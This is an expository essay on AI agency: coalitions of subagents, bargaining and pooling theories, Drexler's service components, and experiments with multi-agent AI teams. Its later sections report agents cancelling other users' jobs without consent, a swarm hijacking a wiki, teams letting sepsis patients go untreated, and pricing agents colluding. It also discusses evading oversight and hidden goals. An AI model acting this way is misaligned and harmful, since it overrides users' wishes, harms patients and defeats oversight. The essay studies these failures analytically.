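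Wei Dai gave an example in which one side would reject maximizing the sum of the two utilities. One AI system gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips, and another gets 1 if at least 60% becomes staples. Suppose a merged system would have a 90% chance of success with paperclips and an 89% chance with staples. If it maximizes the sum, it always makes paperclips, so the staple system won't agree to merge. A coin toss would give them expected utilities of 0.45 and 0.445, which both might accept, but the total of 0.895 is less than the 0.9 from always making paperclips. The two systems could still toss the coin first, then build a maximizer of whichever goal wins. That maximizer would be a unified agent, although the pair did not behave like one when they agreed to the toss.

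### Fairness against the independence axiom

Garrabrant concludes that the independence axiom is the problem. Under what Garrabrant calls geometric rationality, a group works out each member's expected utility from a lottery, then takes the geometric average of these. For two equally weighted members with utilities between 0 and 1, this is √(E[u₁] × E[u₂]). In the cake problem, if getting all 10 cakes is worth 1, giving everything to Alice scores 0 because Bob gets nothing. An even split scores 0.5, and so does a fair coin toss for all the cakes.

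Garrabrant's main example is a married couple choosing a city. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. These utilities fit the story:

| City | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Boston | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| California | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 |

If Alice and Bob can choose only between Atlanta and Boston, they go to Boston. Suppose Bob has an 80% chance of a job in California, and they have to decide where to go if he doesn't get it. Planning on Atlanta gives Alice 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.34 and Bob 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82, for a product of about 0.28. Planning on Boston gives them 0.30 and 0.84, for a product of about 0.25. They plan on Atlanta, because Bob does so well if he gets the job. Adding the same chance of California to both options reverses their preference, which the independence axiom forbids.

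This seems to allow a money pump. If Bob doesn't get the job, somebody could offer to let the couple switch to Boston for a penny. Garrabrant replies that they would refuse because they are updateless, so they still take into account the possibility in which Bob got California. An updateless agent pays in counterfactual mugging for a similar reason, because the coin could have landed the other way.

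Critics have suggested two ways to keep the axiom. Bob could pay Alice to accept Boston, which might leave both better off than going to Atlanta. Garrabrant answers that the example assumes no payment could make up for such a big decision. The couple could also satisfy the axiom by treating "Atlanta after missing out on California" as a different outcome from plain Atlanta, with its own utility. But a similar move makes Shah's twitching robot count as a perfect maximizer, so the axiom would then rule out very little.

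According to *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, philosophers' standard objection to the independence axiom is that it conflicts with two seemingly rational patterns of choice, called Allais and Ellsberg preferences. Allais preferences concern one person's attitude to risk, and Ellsberg preferences concern one person's attitude to unknown probabilities. The infra-Bayesian robot's reversal over the bridge is an example of Ellsberg preferences. Garrabrant's objection is instead based on fairness, so it matters only for an agent with more than one set of interests.

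Wyeth doubts that such a coalition would last, because its members could choose a leader at random and become an ordinary maximizer. Ngo replies that a random leader wastes a great deal. This is true when members have diminishing returns. For example, if two members share 10 cakes and each one's utility is the square root of the number of cakes they get, a random leader who takes all 10 gives each member an average utility of about 1.6, compared with 2.2 from an even split. But if each cake is worth as much as the last, the members lose nothing on average by choosing a leader at random.

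### Markets, auctions and votes

In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo treats bargaining among an agent's goals as the normal way for those goals to develop. An agent can't keep its goals completely fixed, because they depend on concepts that change as it learns. Suppose a medieval believer's highest goal is for their soul to reach heaven. If they come to think that there are no souls and no heaven, they have to drop the goal or find the nearest sensible substitute. The essay makes three assumptions about how an agent does this:

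1. Its goals act like subagents that understand their situation and protect their own interests.
2. It also has a goal of making its other goals simpler and more systematic, and this goal bargains with the rest.
3. Outside incentives don't dominate its behaviour, but they do affect each goal's bargaining position.

Ngo admits that all three are open to doubt. Attributing so much awareness to parts of an AI system is speculative. Training may change a network's goals regardless of any agreement between them. And a later version of the agent may break a burdensome promise made by an earlier, less intelligent one. Ngo hopes that agents will keep such promises because they want their own successors to do the same.

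If the assumptions hold, a very capable system need not end up pursuing one simple goal. A subagent with a crude goal could secure lasting influence early on, before the other subagents became more intelligent. Human oversight might also help, even if the system could evade it. A subagent that shared the aims of the system's operators would have a stronger bargaining position because it could report the others, even if it never did. However, an agent that consults every subagent about every decision may become as dysfunctional as a company in which every department must approve everything.

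Ngo later sketched how a coalition might make decisions. The rules should be incentive-compatible, meaning that each subagent does best by following them honestly. A familiar example is dividing a cake by letting one person cut and the other choose. The sketch uses a different method for each kind of disagreement:

- For predictions, the subagents trade in a market like the one in logical induction, so each can specialize and profit from correcting the others' inconsistencies.
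- For actions, they bid in an auction like the one Oesterheld and colleagues describe. A subagent can profit from predicting one piece of a plan, but a plan usually works only if someone controls all the pieces, so the winner gets control of the whole plan.
- For values, they vote. Ngo suggests drawing one ballot at random, so that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

Random ballots encourage compromise. Suppose two subagents have half the votes each. The first assigns a utility of 1 to X, 0 to Y and 0.7 to a compromise, while the second assigns 1 to Y, 0 to X and 0.7 to the compromise. Each expects a utility of 0.5 if both vote for their favourites, but gets 0.7 if both vote for the compromise. But a subagent can win larger concessions by starting from an extreme position.

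If this worked, the market prices would be the coalition's beliefs and the result of the vote would be its goals. Ngo conjectures that expected utility maximizers bargaining over how to make joint decisions would often settle on something like this arrangement, but calls the work so far vague and tentative.

### When a group counts as one agent

A decision rule that combines several agents may not be an agent. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit argues that AI safety lacks a mathematical theory of agents composed of other agents, and sets three requirements for one. The theory should describe every level with the same type of object, so a theory in which agents vote to produce a contract would fail, because a contract is not an agent. It should be expressive enough for real situations, such as a conflict between levels or a whole that gains power at the expense of its parts. Its objects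 should also represent beliefs and goals. Kulveit would eventually like to use the theory to define what it means for an agent to be kind to its own parts.

As a working test, Kulveit counts a group as an agent if attributing beliefs and desires to it helps predict what it does. A company often passes, and a crowd in a shopping mall usually doesn't. A reviewer of the post proposed a toy model that formalizes part of this. In the model, an action shows intent if it is better than every alternative under some beliefs and some utility function. Suppose two players can each choose heads, choose tails or toss a fair coin, and both toss. Each player's toss can show intent, because someone who expects an opponent to anticipate any definite choice does best by tossing. The pair's joint choice can't, because tossing two coins gives the average utility of the four possible results, and the pair could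 do at least as well by choosing the best result directly.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) turns the idea into a test for models of groups. A group counts as one agent if a simpler model, in which it pursues a single goal, correctly predicts how it responds to changes. In one example, a common type of two-part learning system, an actor chooses actions that a critic rates highly, and the critic learns to predict the reward accurately. Neither part maximizes reward, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a one-step version, the two together behave exactly like an agent that does.

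They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country's citizens voted on how much it would pollute, and each citizen's utility depended on their country's pollution and the world total. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, then predicted the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. They compared these predictions with a forecast of no change.

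| Voting rule | Error when treating countries as agents | Error when forecasting no change |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule picks the option with the highest total of reported utilities and charges voters for the harm their votes do to others, so that reporting honestly is in their interest. This suggests a partial answer to Ngo, since a group can maximize a sum and still be incentive-compatible if its members can make such payments. The random dictator rule lets one randomly chosen citizen decide. No single forecast can remove that randomness, but the one-agent model's forecasts were even worse than a forecast of no change. Ngo's random ballot is the same rule, so a coalition that used it might look like an agent only after its members had bargained and agreed on a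 common vote.

### Subagents as probability distributions

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) represent agents at every level as probability distributions over outcomes. An agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. This approach draws on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which a goal is a prediction that an agent acts to make true. Lee and colleagues also appeal to language model training, which rewards a model for giving a high log probability to the text that actually comes next.

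A group of agents P₁ to Pₙ with weights β₁ to βₙ that add up to 1 forms the logarithmic pool

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Taking the logarithm shows that this is Harsanyi's weighted sum, apart from a constant. But the group doesn't simply pick the outcome with the highest sum, as a maximizer would. It produces every outcome with some probability, and the probability rises with the sum. Every member also has a veto, because an outcome to which any one of them gives no probability gets none from the group. The alternative is a linear pool, which takes the weighted average of the probabilities themselves.

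A member gains from joining if its expected utility is higher under the group's distribution than under its own:

Δᵢ = E_P[log Pᵢ] − E_Pᵢ[log Pᵢ] = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ)

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the group's distribution departs from the member's. A member therefore gains only if the group is more certain than the member, with an entropy that is lower by more than the KL divergence.

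Suppose two members with equal weights agree about the most likely of three outcomes and differ slightly about the others. The first assigns them probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, and the second assigns 0.90, 0.03 and 0.07. Their pool is about 0.908, 0.046 and 0.046. With natural logarithms, each member's expected utility rises from −0.386 to −0.381. The pool's lower entropy adds 0.014 to each member's expected utility, and its divergence from that member's distribution subtracts 0.008.

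If the members disagree more, both lose. If the first assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and the second assigns 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the pool is about 0.556, 0.222 and 0.222, and each member's expected utility falls from −0.943 to −1.100. The pool is more spread out than either member's distribution and far from both.

Lee and colleagues prove that with three or more outcomes, there are groups of any size in which every member strictly gains. In their construction, as in the first example, every member is nearly certain of one shared outcome and gives a small probability to its own private outcome. The pool almost eliminates the private outcomes.

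Two members who disagree can never both gain when there are only two outcomes. If a member gives the first outcome a probability of xᵢ and the group gives it x, the member's gain is (x − xᵢ) log(xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ)). A member that favours an outcome therefore gains only if the group gives that outcome a higher probability than the member does. But the group's probability always lies between those of its members. If they give the first outcome 60% and 80%, the pool gives it about 71%, so the first member gains and the second loses. If they favour different outcomes, both lose.

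Linear pooling cannot make every member better off, however many outcomes there are. The entropy of an average is higher than the average of the entropies, so the weighted sum of the members' gains is negative unless the members are identical. In the first three-outcome example, a linear pool would lower each member's expected utility from −0.386 to −0.403. Lee and colleagues compare linear pooling to a random dictator, because the group in effect picks a member at random and does what that member would do.

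The theory also covers subagents that have subagents of their own. If a member is split into parts whose pooled distribution matches its own, the larger group's pooled distribution doesn't change. But even if the member gains from joining the group, one of its parts may lose. For some sets of agents, no choice of weights lets every agent gain. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes a related point about separate AI agents, which may act badly as a group even if each is well aligned.

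The theory meets Kulveit's first requirement, because it represents both a group and its members as probability distributions. It only partly meets the expressiveness requirement. It can describe a conflict between levels, but its members don't bargain, learn or respond to each other's strategies, the behaviors that led Ngo to look beyond Harsanyi's theorem.

### Whether log probability measures welfare

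The results about who gains depend on treating log probability as a measure of what an agent wants. One difficulty is that such an agent would always do better by changing its behaviour to concentrate on the outcome it already considers most likely, unless it gives every outcome the same probability.

If the first member in the example leaves the group, squares its three probabilities and rescales them to about 0.993, 0.006 and 0.001, its expected utility rises from −0.386 to −0.124. That is far more than the 0.006 it gained by joining. Most of what the measure counts as a benefit of cooperation may therefore come from becoming more certain, which a member can do alone.

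Training scores a model's log probabilities on real text, while Lee and colleagues score a member's log probabilities on outcomes that the group itself produces. If the three outcomes really occurred 90%, 7% and 3% of the time, the original member would get an average training score of −0.386, the best possible, and the sharpened version would get −0.569. Training would therefore penalize the added certainty that the welfare measure rewards, so the way developers train models is weak support for that measure.

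A prediction can also differ from a wish, as when a forecaster expects rain but hopes for sun. Lee and colleagues' general definition allows for this by giving each agent a separate welfare function. Suppose one member gives the first outcome a 90% probability but wants the second, while another gives the second 90% but wants the first. Pooling their probabilities with equal weight gives each outcome 50%, so each member's chance of getting what it wants rises from 10% to 50%. The impossibility result for two outcomes therefore depends on using log probability as welfare.

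### Helpful and antagonistic personas

Lee and colleagues apply their theory to the Waluigi effect, named after the villainous counterpart of the video-game character Luigi. Some users of language models have reported that after developers train a model to be helpful, it becomes easier to prompt it into the opposite behaviour. In the theory, a helpful persona and an antagonistic one are both subagents, each with a weight in the model's overall distribution. Training or prompting can change the weights, but they must add up to 1.

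The theorem assumes that the helpful persona's weight rises while the model's overall behaviour changes little. To offset that rise, the antagonistic persona's weight must rise too, unless another persona that pulls in the helpful direction loses weight.

In a simplified version with one dimension, each unit of weight on the helpful persona moves the model by +2, each unit on the antagonistic persona moves it by −1, and weight on a neutral persona has no effect. If the helpful persona gains 0.1 in weight, it moves the model by 0.2. If the model may move by at most 0.05 in total, the antagonistic persona must gain at least 0.15, and the neutral persona must lose at least 0.25 to keep the total weight constant.

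The result depends mostly on the limit on total movement. If the model may move by 0.2, the antagonistic persona doesn't need to get stronger. Developers who train a model to be helpful usually want its behaviour to change, although they often limit how far it departs from the original model to preserve its abilities. The theorem therefore shows one way the effect could arise, but it doesn't imply that every improvement in a model's character strengthens an opposite character.

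A second theorem compares two ways of making a harmful outcome less likely within a fixed limit on how much the model may change. The first method only reinforces the helpful persona, while the second brings out the antagonistic persona and then suppresses it. Lee and colleagues prove that the second method reduces the probability of the outcome strictly more, to a first approximation that holds for small changes. They present their analysis of personas as a theoretical baseline, and say that "Luigi" and "Waluigi" name components of a probability model that need not correspond to any identifiable part of a trained network.

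### Is AIXI still the right standard?

Wyeth argues that a theory of agency doesn't need coalitions. A simple chess engine, which searches for good moves and scores positions with a fixed formula, has no subagents. A program that approximates AIXI clearly separates its beliefs from its reward, and it has learned a variety of games from scratch. A theory that defined every agent as a group of subagents would also have to explain where the division stops.

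Wyeth accepts that subagents can be useful, but expects evolution or training to keep them only if they help the whole form accurate beliefs and achieve its goals. The Portuguese man o' war, for example, is a colony of small, specialized organisms, yet most people take it for a single jellyfish. Its members work together so well that an observer can predict what the colony does without knowing about them. On this view, an ideal like AIXI remains the right standard for an agent, and a coalition of subagents is one way to approximate it.

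Ngo agrees that the two kinds of agent converge in the limit of perfect optimality. Stockfish, a chess program, can safely make a move that violates every ordinary principle of chess because it has calculated so many continuations. An agent that can't plan that precisely in the real world needs protection against its own clever plans. One subagent may have good reason, from experience, to expect another's plan to fail even if it can't find the flaw. Combining their ways of thinking into a single model would lose some of what each one knows. Ngo thinks this will hold even for systems far more intelligent than people. The division into subagents stops at very simple ones, such as a subagent that cares only about picking up a cup within the next second, and Ngo is willing to call these utility maximizers.

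Wyeth then asked whether Ngo was only making a claim about structure, that forming a coalition is a robust way to behave approximately like an agent with one set of beliefs and goals. Ngo said no, because the standard model doesn't describe agents that have to invent new concepts, and nobody knows what "approximately" means for them. Wyeth later became more doubtful that Bayesian reasoning is a complete theory of intelligence, partly because a realistic agent's hypotheses may never include the true world. But Wyeth still wasn't convinced that coalitions are the right replacement.

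Evidence from trained networks could help settle the matter. Ngo hopes to search their internal activity for the patterns that a finished theory would predict. He imagines explaining perhaps 80% of the variation in a system's choices from its largest subagents, then 80% of the rest from those subagents' parts. One sceptic expects current networks to be too messy for this. Lee and colleagues also prove that any distribution in their framework can be split into any number of distinct subagents, so a researcher who finds a set of subagents that reproduces a model's behaviour still has to show that the network contains them.

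## Systems built from separate components

Subagents inside a trained network are hard to find because nobody deliberately put them there. Engineers can also build a system from separate parts, so that each part has a known job and none has to be an agent. Eric Drexler made the fullest case for this design in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report from the Future of Humanity Institute. He objected that much work on AI safety treated very capable AI and a very capable agent as the same thing.

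### Intelligence as a set of services

In Drexler's model, each component provides a service, such as translating a text or recognizing an image. Some services coordinate others and some develop new ones, so the collection can eventually cover almost any task. AI research also consists of human tasks, so if AI can automate human tasks in general, it can automate these one by one. The technology can therefore improve itself faster and faster even though no component rewrites itself or has the goal of doing so.

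Drexler expects strong optimization to make such components safer in some ways. Optimizing for one task can remove other abilities, as when engineers optimize a racing car for speed and end up with a car that can't carry passengers. If a component's objective covers one short task and penalizes computing time and side effects, gathering extra resources lowers its score. A translation program also gains nothing by continuing to exist after it returns its translation, so the argument about instrumental goals barely applies to it.

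Each component may satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but Drexler points out that this implies little. For example, a system that acts only once can't have inconsistent preferences. Rational components also don't have to form a rational whole, and a collection of services need not meet the conditions of Harsanyi's theorem. Designers may even want the components to conflict, with one proposing plans and another looking for flaws in them.

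This protection fails if the parts collude. Two FairBots are fixed programs, and they cooperate without exchanging a message. Drexler argues that fixed functions can't collude because they can't negotiate or adapt to another system's purposes, but the FairBot example shows that this doesn't rule out collusion. His other safeguards are more convincing. They include giving the components different knowledge and roles, and using critics with no memory of earlier rounds.

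Drexler also expected people to keep control of strategy. Missile defence and high-frequency trading need decisions faster than a person can make them, but long-term plans do not. A system that can make excellent decisions can also offer people excellent options to choose from. Drexler did not claim that a world of AI services would be safe. Someone could use the services to build a dangerous agent, or they might combine into something like an agent by accident.

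The report appeared a month before OpenAI's paper on GPT-2, and critics later said it had overlooked foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Drexler had imagined specialized systems for specialized services. Four years later, he accepted that language models weakened the argument that a single general system would be too complicated to build, and that general agents might be easier to reach than the report had assumed. But companies still used training and prompts to fit the models to particular jobs, so a general model could fill a narrow role.

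### Which parts have to sit together

Researchers influenced by Drexler have divided agency into four parts: goals, knowledge of the situation, the ability to plan and the ability to act. The delivery robot has all four, but they could also be split among a customer who sets the goal, a traffic service that provides knowledge of the roads, a program that plans the route and a courier who makes the delivery.

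People already divide agency in several ways. Someone who describes a problem to a coach or a chatbot gets only a plan in return. A doctor who runs tests and recommends a treatment supplies both knowledge and a plan, but the patient supplies the goal and takes the pills. A web designer plans and does the work, but only the client fully understands the purpose of the brief. The executor of a will does everything except choose the goal.

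None of the four parts has to be in the same component as any other, but each handover between components takes time, and a planner given a poor description of the situation will plan for the wrong situation. The agents in Richens and colleagues' theorem combine knowledge and planning but receive a new goal for each task.

It is less clear whether developers can train a powerful planner that has no goals of its own. Planning for a goal doesn't require having it, since people can work out how a burglar would get into their house without wanting to burgle it. But training might produce strong general planners only with some goal mixed in, or a developer might secretly insert one. The user would then get plans that also served somebody else's purpose. A milder bias, such as never suggesting anything illegal, is much less worrying because it gives the planner no reason to seek power.

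### Whether agency is a natural kind

A more radical view is that there is no deep fact about which systems are agents. One critic of the unified model argues that agency is a category like "weed", which reflects what gardeners want, rather than a natural kind like gold, which reflects how the world itself is divided. The argument borrows from Derek Parfit, who held that questions about whether someone is the same person are really questions about other facts, such as how their memories and character are connected. Similarly, once we know how a system maintains its boundary, models itself and processes information, there may be nothing further to discover about whether it is an agent.

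The critic's practical worry is that people who see agency as a natural kind treat the expected utility maximizer as its pure form and expect every system to develop towards it. If that expectation shapes training data or methods, it may help cause systems to develop that way.

One reply is that the standard is too strict. On the philosopher W. V. Quine's view, a category is natural enough if it is useful to science, and by that test agency does as well as many concepts in biology. Others replied that the critic had refuted only the utility-maximizer model, and that a looser idea of goal-directed systems still helps people foresee how AI could go wrong. Evolution and reinforcement learning both tend to produce such systems. Vanessa Kosoy defends studying them on the practical grounds that people fear systems with bad goals and also want machines that achieve goals. Anyone who wants an AI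 system to run a company will try to build a goal-directed one.

The critic answered that people govern institutions through vague missions, social norms, and checks and balances, but admitted they had no such proposal for AI. The objection undermines the inference from "this system is an agent" to "it will become a maximizer", which the coherence theorems don't support either. It gives no reason to think that goal-directed systems will be rare or harmless, and the critic did not say they would be.

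### A research project under each model

Nate Soares once described a superintelligent system with the task of curing cancer. It might steal resources, kidnap test subjects, or build so many robotic laboratories that they damaged the biosphere. Drexler replied that biomedical research is not one task. It includes designing experiments, modelling cells, allocating money, reviewing competing proposals and treating patients, and the law already requires human oversight of several of these. The two models give different answers to some basic questions about the project:

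| Question | Unified agent | Separate components |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the goal? | In the agent, which works out every task from it | With the people who commission the work |
| What persists between tasks? | The agent's goal, beliefs and plans | Shared records and results |
| Who can halt it? | Its operators, unless it stops them | Funders, laboratories and regulators, each for their own part |
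| What is likely to go wrong? | It sacrifices whatever the goal leaves out | Nobody deals with harms that fall between the parts |

Individual components are easier to halt, but halting the whole system may be harder, because the remaining components can keep running or replace the one that was halted.

A project from September 2026 fits the component model on most of these points. The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how AI agents proved that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The agents worked in groups and could message others in their group. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once, and the proof came about 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents sent 2.7 million messages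 while working on the problem.

OpenAI's staff controlled the goal. They gave some groups of agents versions of the problem that required proving the Navier–Stokes equations never break down, and gave other groups versions that required proving they can. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem in about 50 hours, the staff moved agents from other famous problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. They also switched the agents to a further-trained model partway through, so the written results, rather than the model, lasted from start to finish.

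However, each of these components was a general agent that could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, not one of the bounded services Drexler had in mind. OpenAI monitored and isolated them. Such precautions are not excessive. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) mentions a swarm of agents that hijacked a public wiki.

### Why tools might turn into agents

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky proposed that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. Such a tool calculates which action would score best and displays the answer, while an agent also takes the action. The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will outcompete tools.

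The economic reason is that people want results more than advice, and waiting for a person slows everything down. If a decision takes a minute of computing and a minute of human review, an infinitely fast computer would only halve the total time. Human review may also stop improving decisions. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of a program, human judgement once improved on the program's choices, but from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicking on the wrong square.

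The other reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose its own data, experiments and computing time will learn faster than one that has to use what it is given. Gwern also gives a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools, since an agent can always choose to only answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act.

*Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan that uses the resources they have. The tool is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let the tool act.

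The economic prediction has held up well. Programs that once suggested code now write, run and fix it. Paliskara and colleagues cite a projection that one such program, Claude Code, will write over 20% of public GitHub commits by the end of 2026. The evidence on intelligence is more mixed. One reply to Gwern was that most of the intelligence would come from very large models trained to predict fixed data, with agents as a layer on top. Language models did get much of their ability that way, although developers then used reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning.

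Gwern also uses "action" broadly enough to include a network selecting which parts of its input to process most, as a translation program does with every sentence. Such actions can make a system more capable without giving it a goal that lasts beyond the sentence. The argument is therefore good evidence that components will become agents, but much weaker evidence that they will merge into a single agent. In the Navier–Stokes project, thousands of agents became components of a larger system, but people still decided what it should work on.

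### One agent against several

OpenAI did not report what a single agent could have done with the same computing budget, so its success doesn't show how much the division of labour helped. Earlier controlled studies, which Paliskara and colleagues review, had mixed results. Teams of agents in simulated consulting and software firms were more effective than single agents but less aligned. But a single agent often matched a team running on one model, and across 260 controlled configurations, coordination lowered accuracy on sequential tasks.

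Those studies mostly gave the agents a shared goal. Paliskara and colleagues looked at agents that serve different people and have to share a limited resource. They compared a single coordinator serving every user with a team that had a separate agent for each user, using 77 scenarios and up to five models. In the computing task, 4 to 16 researchers shared a budget too small for all their jobs. In the software task, four programmers wanted fixes merged before a deadline that left time for only some of them. In the clinic task, agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar and rebook the patients they displaced. The figures below are for teams whose agents could communicate. The first two rows give the value achieved as a share of the best possible, and the others give the success rate.

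| Task | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merging software fixes | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, each patient's facts in one call | 83% | 71% | 89% | 85% |
| Clinic, facts spread over several calls | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |

In a fourth task, agents filled a shared food order or travel booking, and one user had a special request. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

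Large teams did particularly badly. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from 4 to 16 agents, the percentage of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Communication didn't always help either. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81% of the time without messaging and 69.5% with it, perhaps because both kinds of team could already share information through the patients' notes.

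The remedies that worked suggest that the programmers' agents lacked one part of the unified model, a common ranking. Their merge order matched the fixes' order of value for only 19% to 49% of pairs, compared with at least 97% for the coordinator. When the researchers gave a team and its leader the release manager's priorities, and the leader began by dropping the last fix, the team achieved 97% of the best possible value. Opus 5 agents that knew the priorities did about as well without a leader.

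The booking agents lacked shared beliefs. The special request almost always reached the agent that placed the order, but about half the time that agent ordered before reading it. A software rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46% for simply running them again.

In the clinic, the agents often had trouble acting on their beliefs. When an Opus 5 team missed a patient and the facts were spread over several calls, the agent responsible had all the facts in 57% of cases. Clear instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from other callers raised the team's overall success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator succeeded 84.3% of the time without those instructions.

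A coordinator is not better for everyone, though. The computing-budget scores measure total value, so a researcher with unimportant jobs might prefer a separate agent. But other users' agents might interfere with those jobs. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, and runs with such interference usually scored higher.

### Whether safe parts make a safe whole

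Some failures happen even when users don't conflict. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave all the agents the same goals and underlying model. They compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, and repeated the experiment with five Claude models, usually about 30 times for each arrangement.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27 of them. Treating only those 27 and discharging everyone else would cost $1,445 per patient. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents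 would give up.

Teams sacrificed more patients than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's program had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In another task, the agents built a news recommender that had to trade readership against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A team's behavior is therefore hard to predict from tests of a single agent or from tests of the team on a different task.

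The agents failed to act as a unified agent even though they ran on the same model, which made the safer choice when it worked alone. A group that respected its members' unanimous preferences, as Harsanyi's theorem requires, would also have made the safer choice.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished sepsis program and notice that it missed patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix it, since the fault often lay outside their own assignment. Across the models, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more cases than a team. The difference shrank to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it. The model that labelled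 these behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to quote evidence for each. For the recommender, this explanation held consistently only for Opus 4.7.

Several obvious remedies were unreliable, including a group chat, mutual review, and telling every programmer to take responsibility for the whole system. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. The specification didn't lead the agents to test more, so it seems to have worked by making them more cautious. On the recommender, the combination brought most models within a few points of the single agent, but Opus 4.6 was still 8 points behind.

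In a further test, teams of eleven or twelve agents wrote consulting proposals, some for clients with unethical aims such as evading sanctions. Teams running on Opus 4.1 wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did, but adding an independent ethics lead made the teams' proposals more ethical than the single agent's. Most of the newer models had a smaller gap between teams and single agents.

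### Governing many agents at once

If combining safe agents can produce an unsafe system, testing each agent separately is not enough. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider a future in which general intelligence first appears as a patchwork of specialized agents that trade and delegate tasks over shared infrastructure. They call for benchmarks, test environments and governance standards that apply to the whole network.

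*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai et al., 2026) proposes governing such networks through a "governance graph", which defines who may act, what others can observe, which actions carry a penalty, and how evidence is recorded and reviewed. In simulated markets, pricing agents have divided up products among themselves without any instruction to collude. Retraining each agent may not help, because each one is already doing its job. A governance graph is instead meant to make collusion unprofitable by monitoring the agents as they trade and penalizing those that collude.

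Penalties work only on agents that respond to incentives fairly consistently, so the proposal assumes something close to the unified model for each member of the network. Penalties also seem poorly suited to addressing diffusion of responsibility. The agents in the sepsis experiment had nothing to gain from missed cases, and giving one of them the authority to act helped. Pierucci and colleagues' framework also includes enforcement roles, which have more support from the team experiments than penalties do.

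Somebody must also be able to impose the rules. A company can appoint a safety lead for its own agents, but when agents belonging to strangers share a calendar or code repository, there may be nobody to appoint one. The platform's owner can still set conditions for using it, as the researchers did when they blocked checkout until an agent had read its messages.

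## Do language models have one stable set of preferences?

The agents in the sepsis experiment all ran on the same model and still failed to act as one agent. A separate question is whether a model answering alone has the single preference ordering that a unified agent needs. Researchers can test this more thoroughly than with a person, because a model will answer hundreds of thousands of questions about its preferences.

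Researchers usually test this by describing two outcomes to a model and making it choose between them. After many such choices, they fit a utility score to each outcome, then check whether the scores predict choices left out of the fitting. If they do, the model's answers are consistent with a single ranking.

### Fitting utilities to answers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of this kind on 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two of these at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked every question with the options in both orders, since the order can affect the answer.

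A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so the fit treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If a parrot has a mean utility of 1, a kayak has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot Φ(1) = 84% of the time. The fitting procedure looks for the means and variances that best match the recorded choices.

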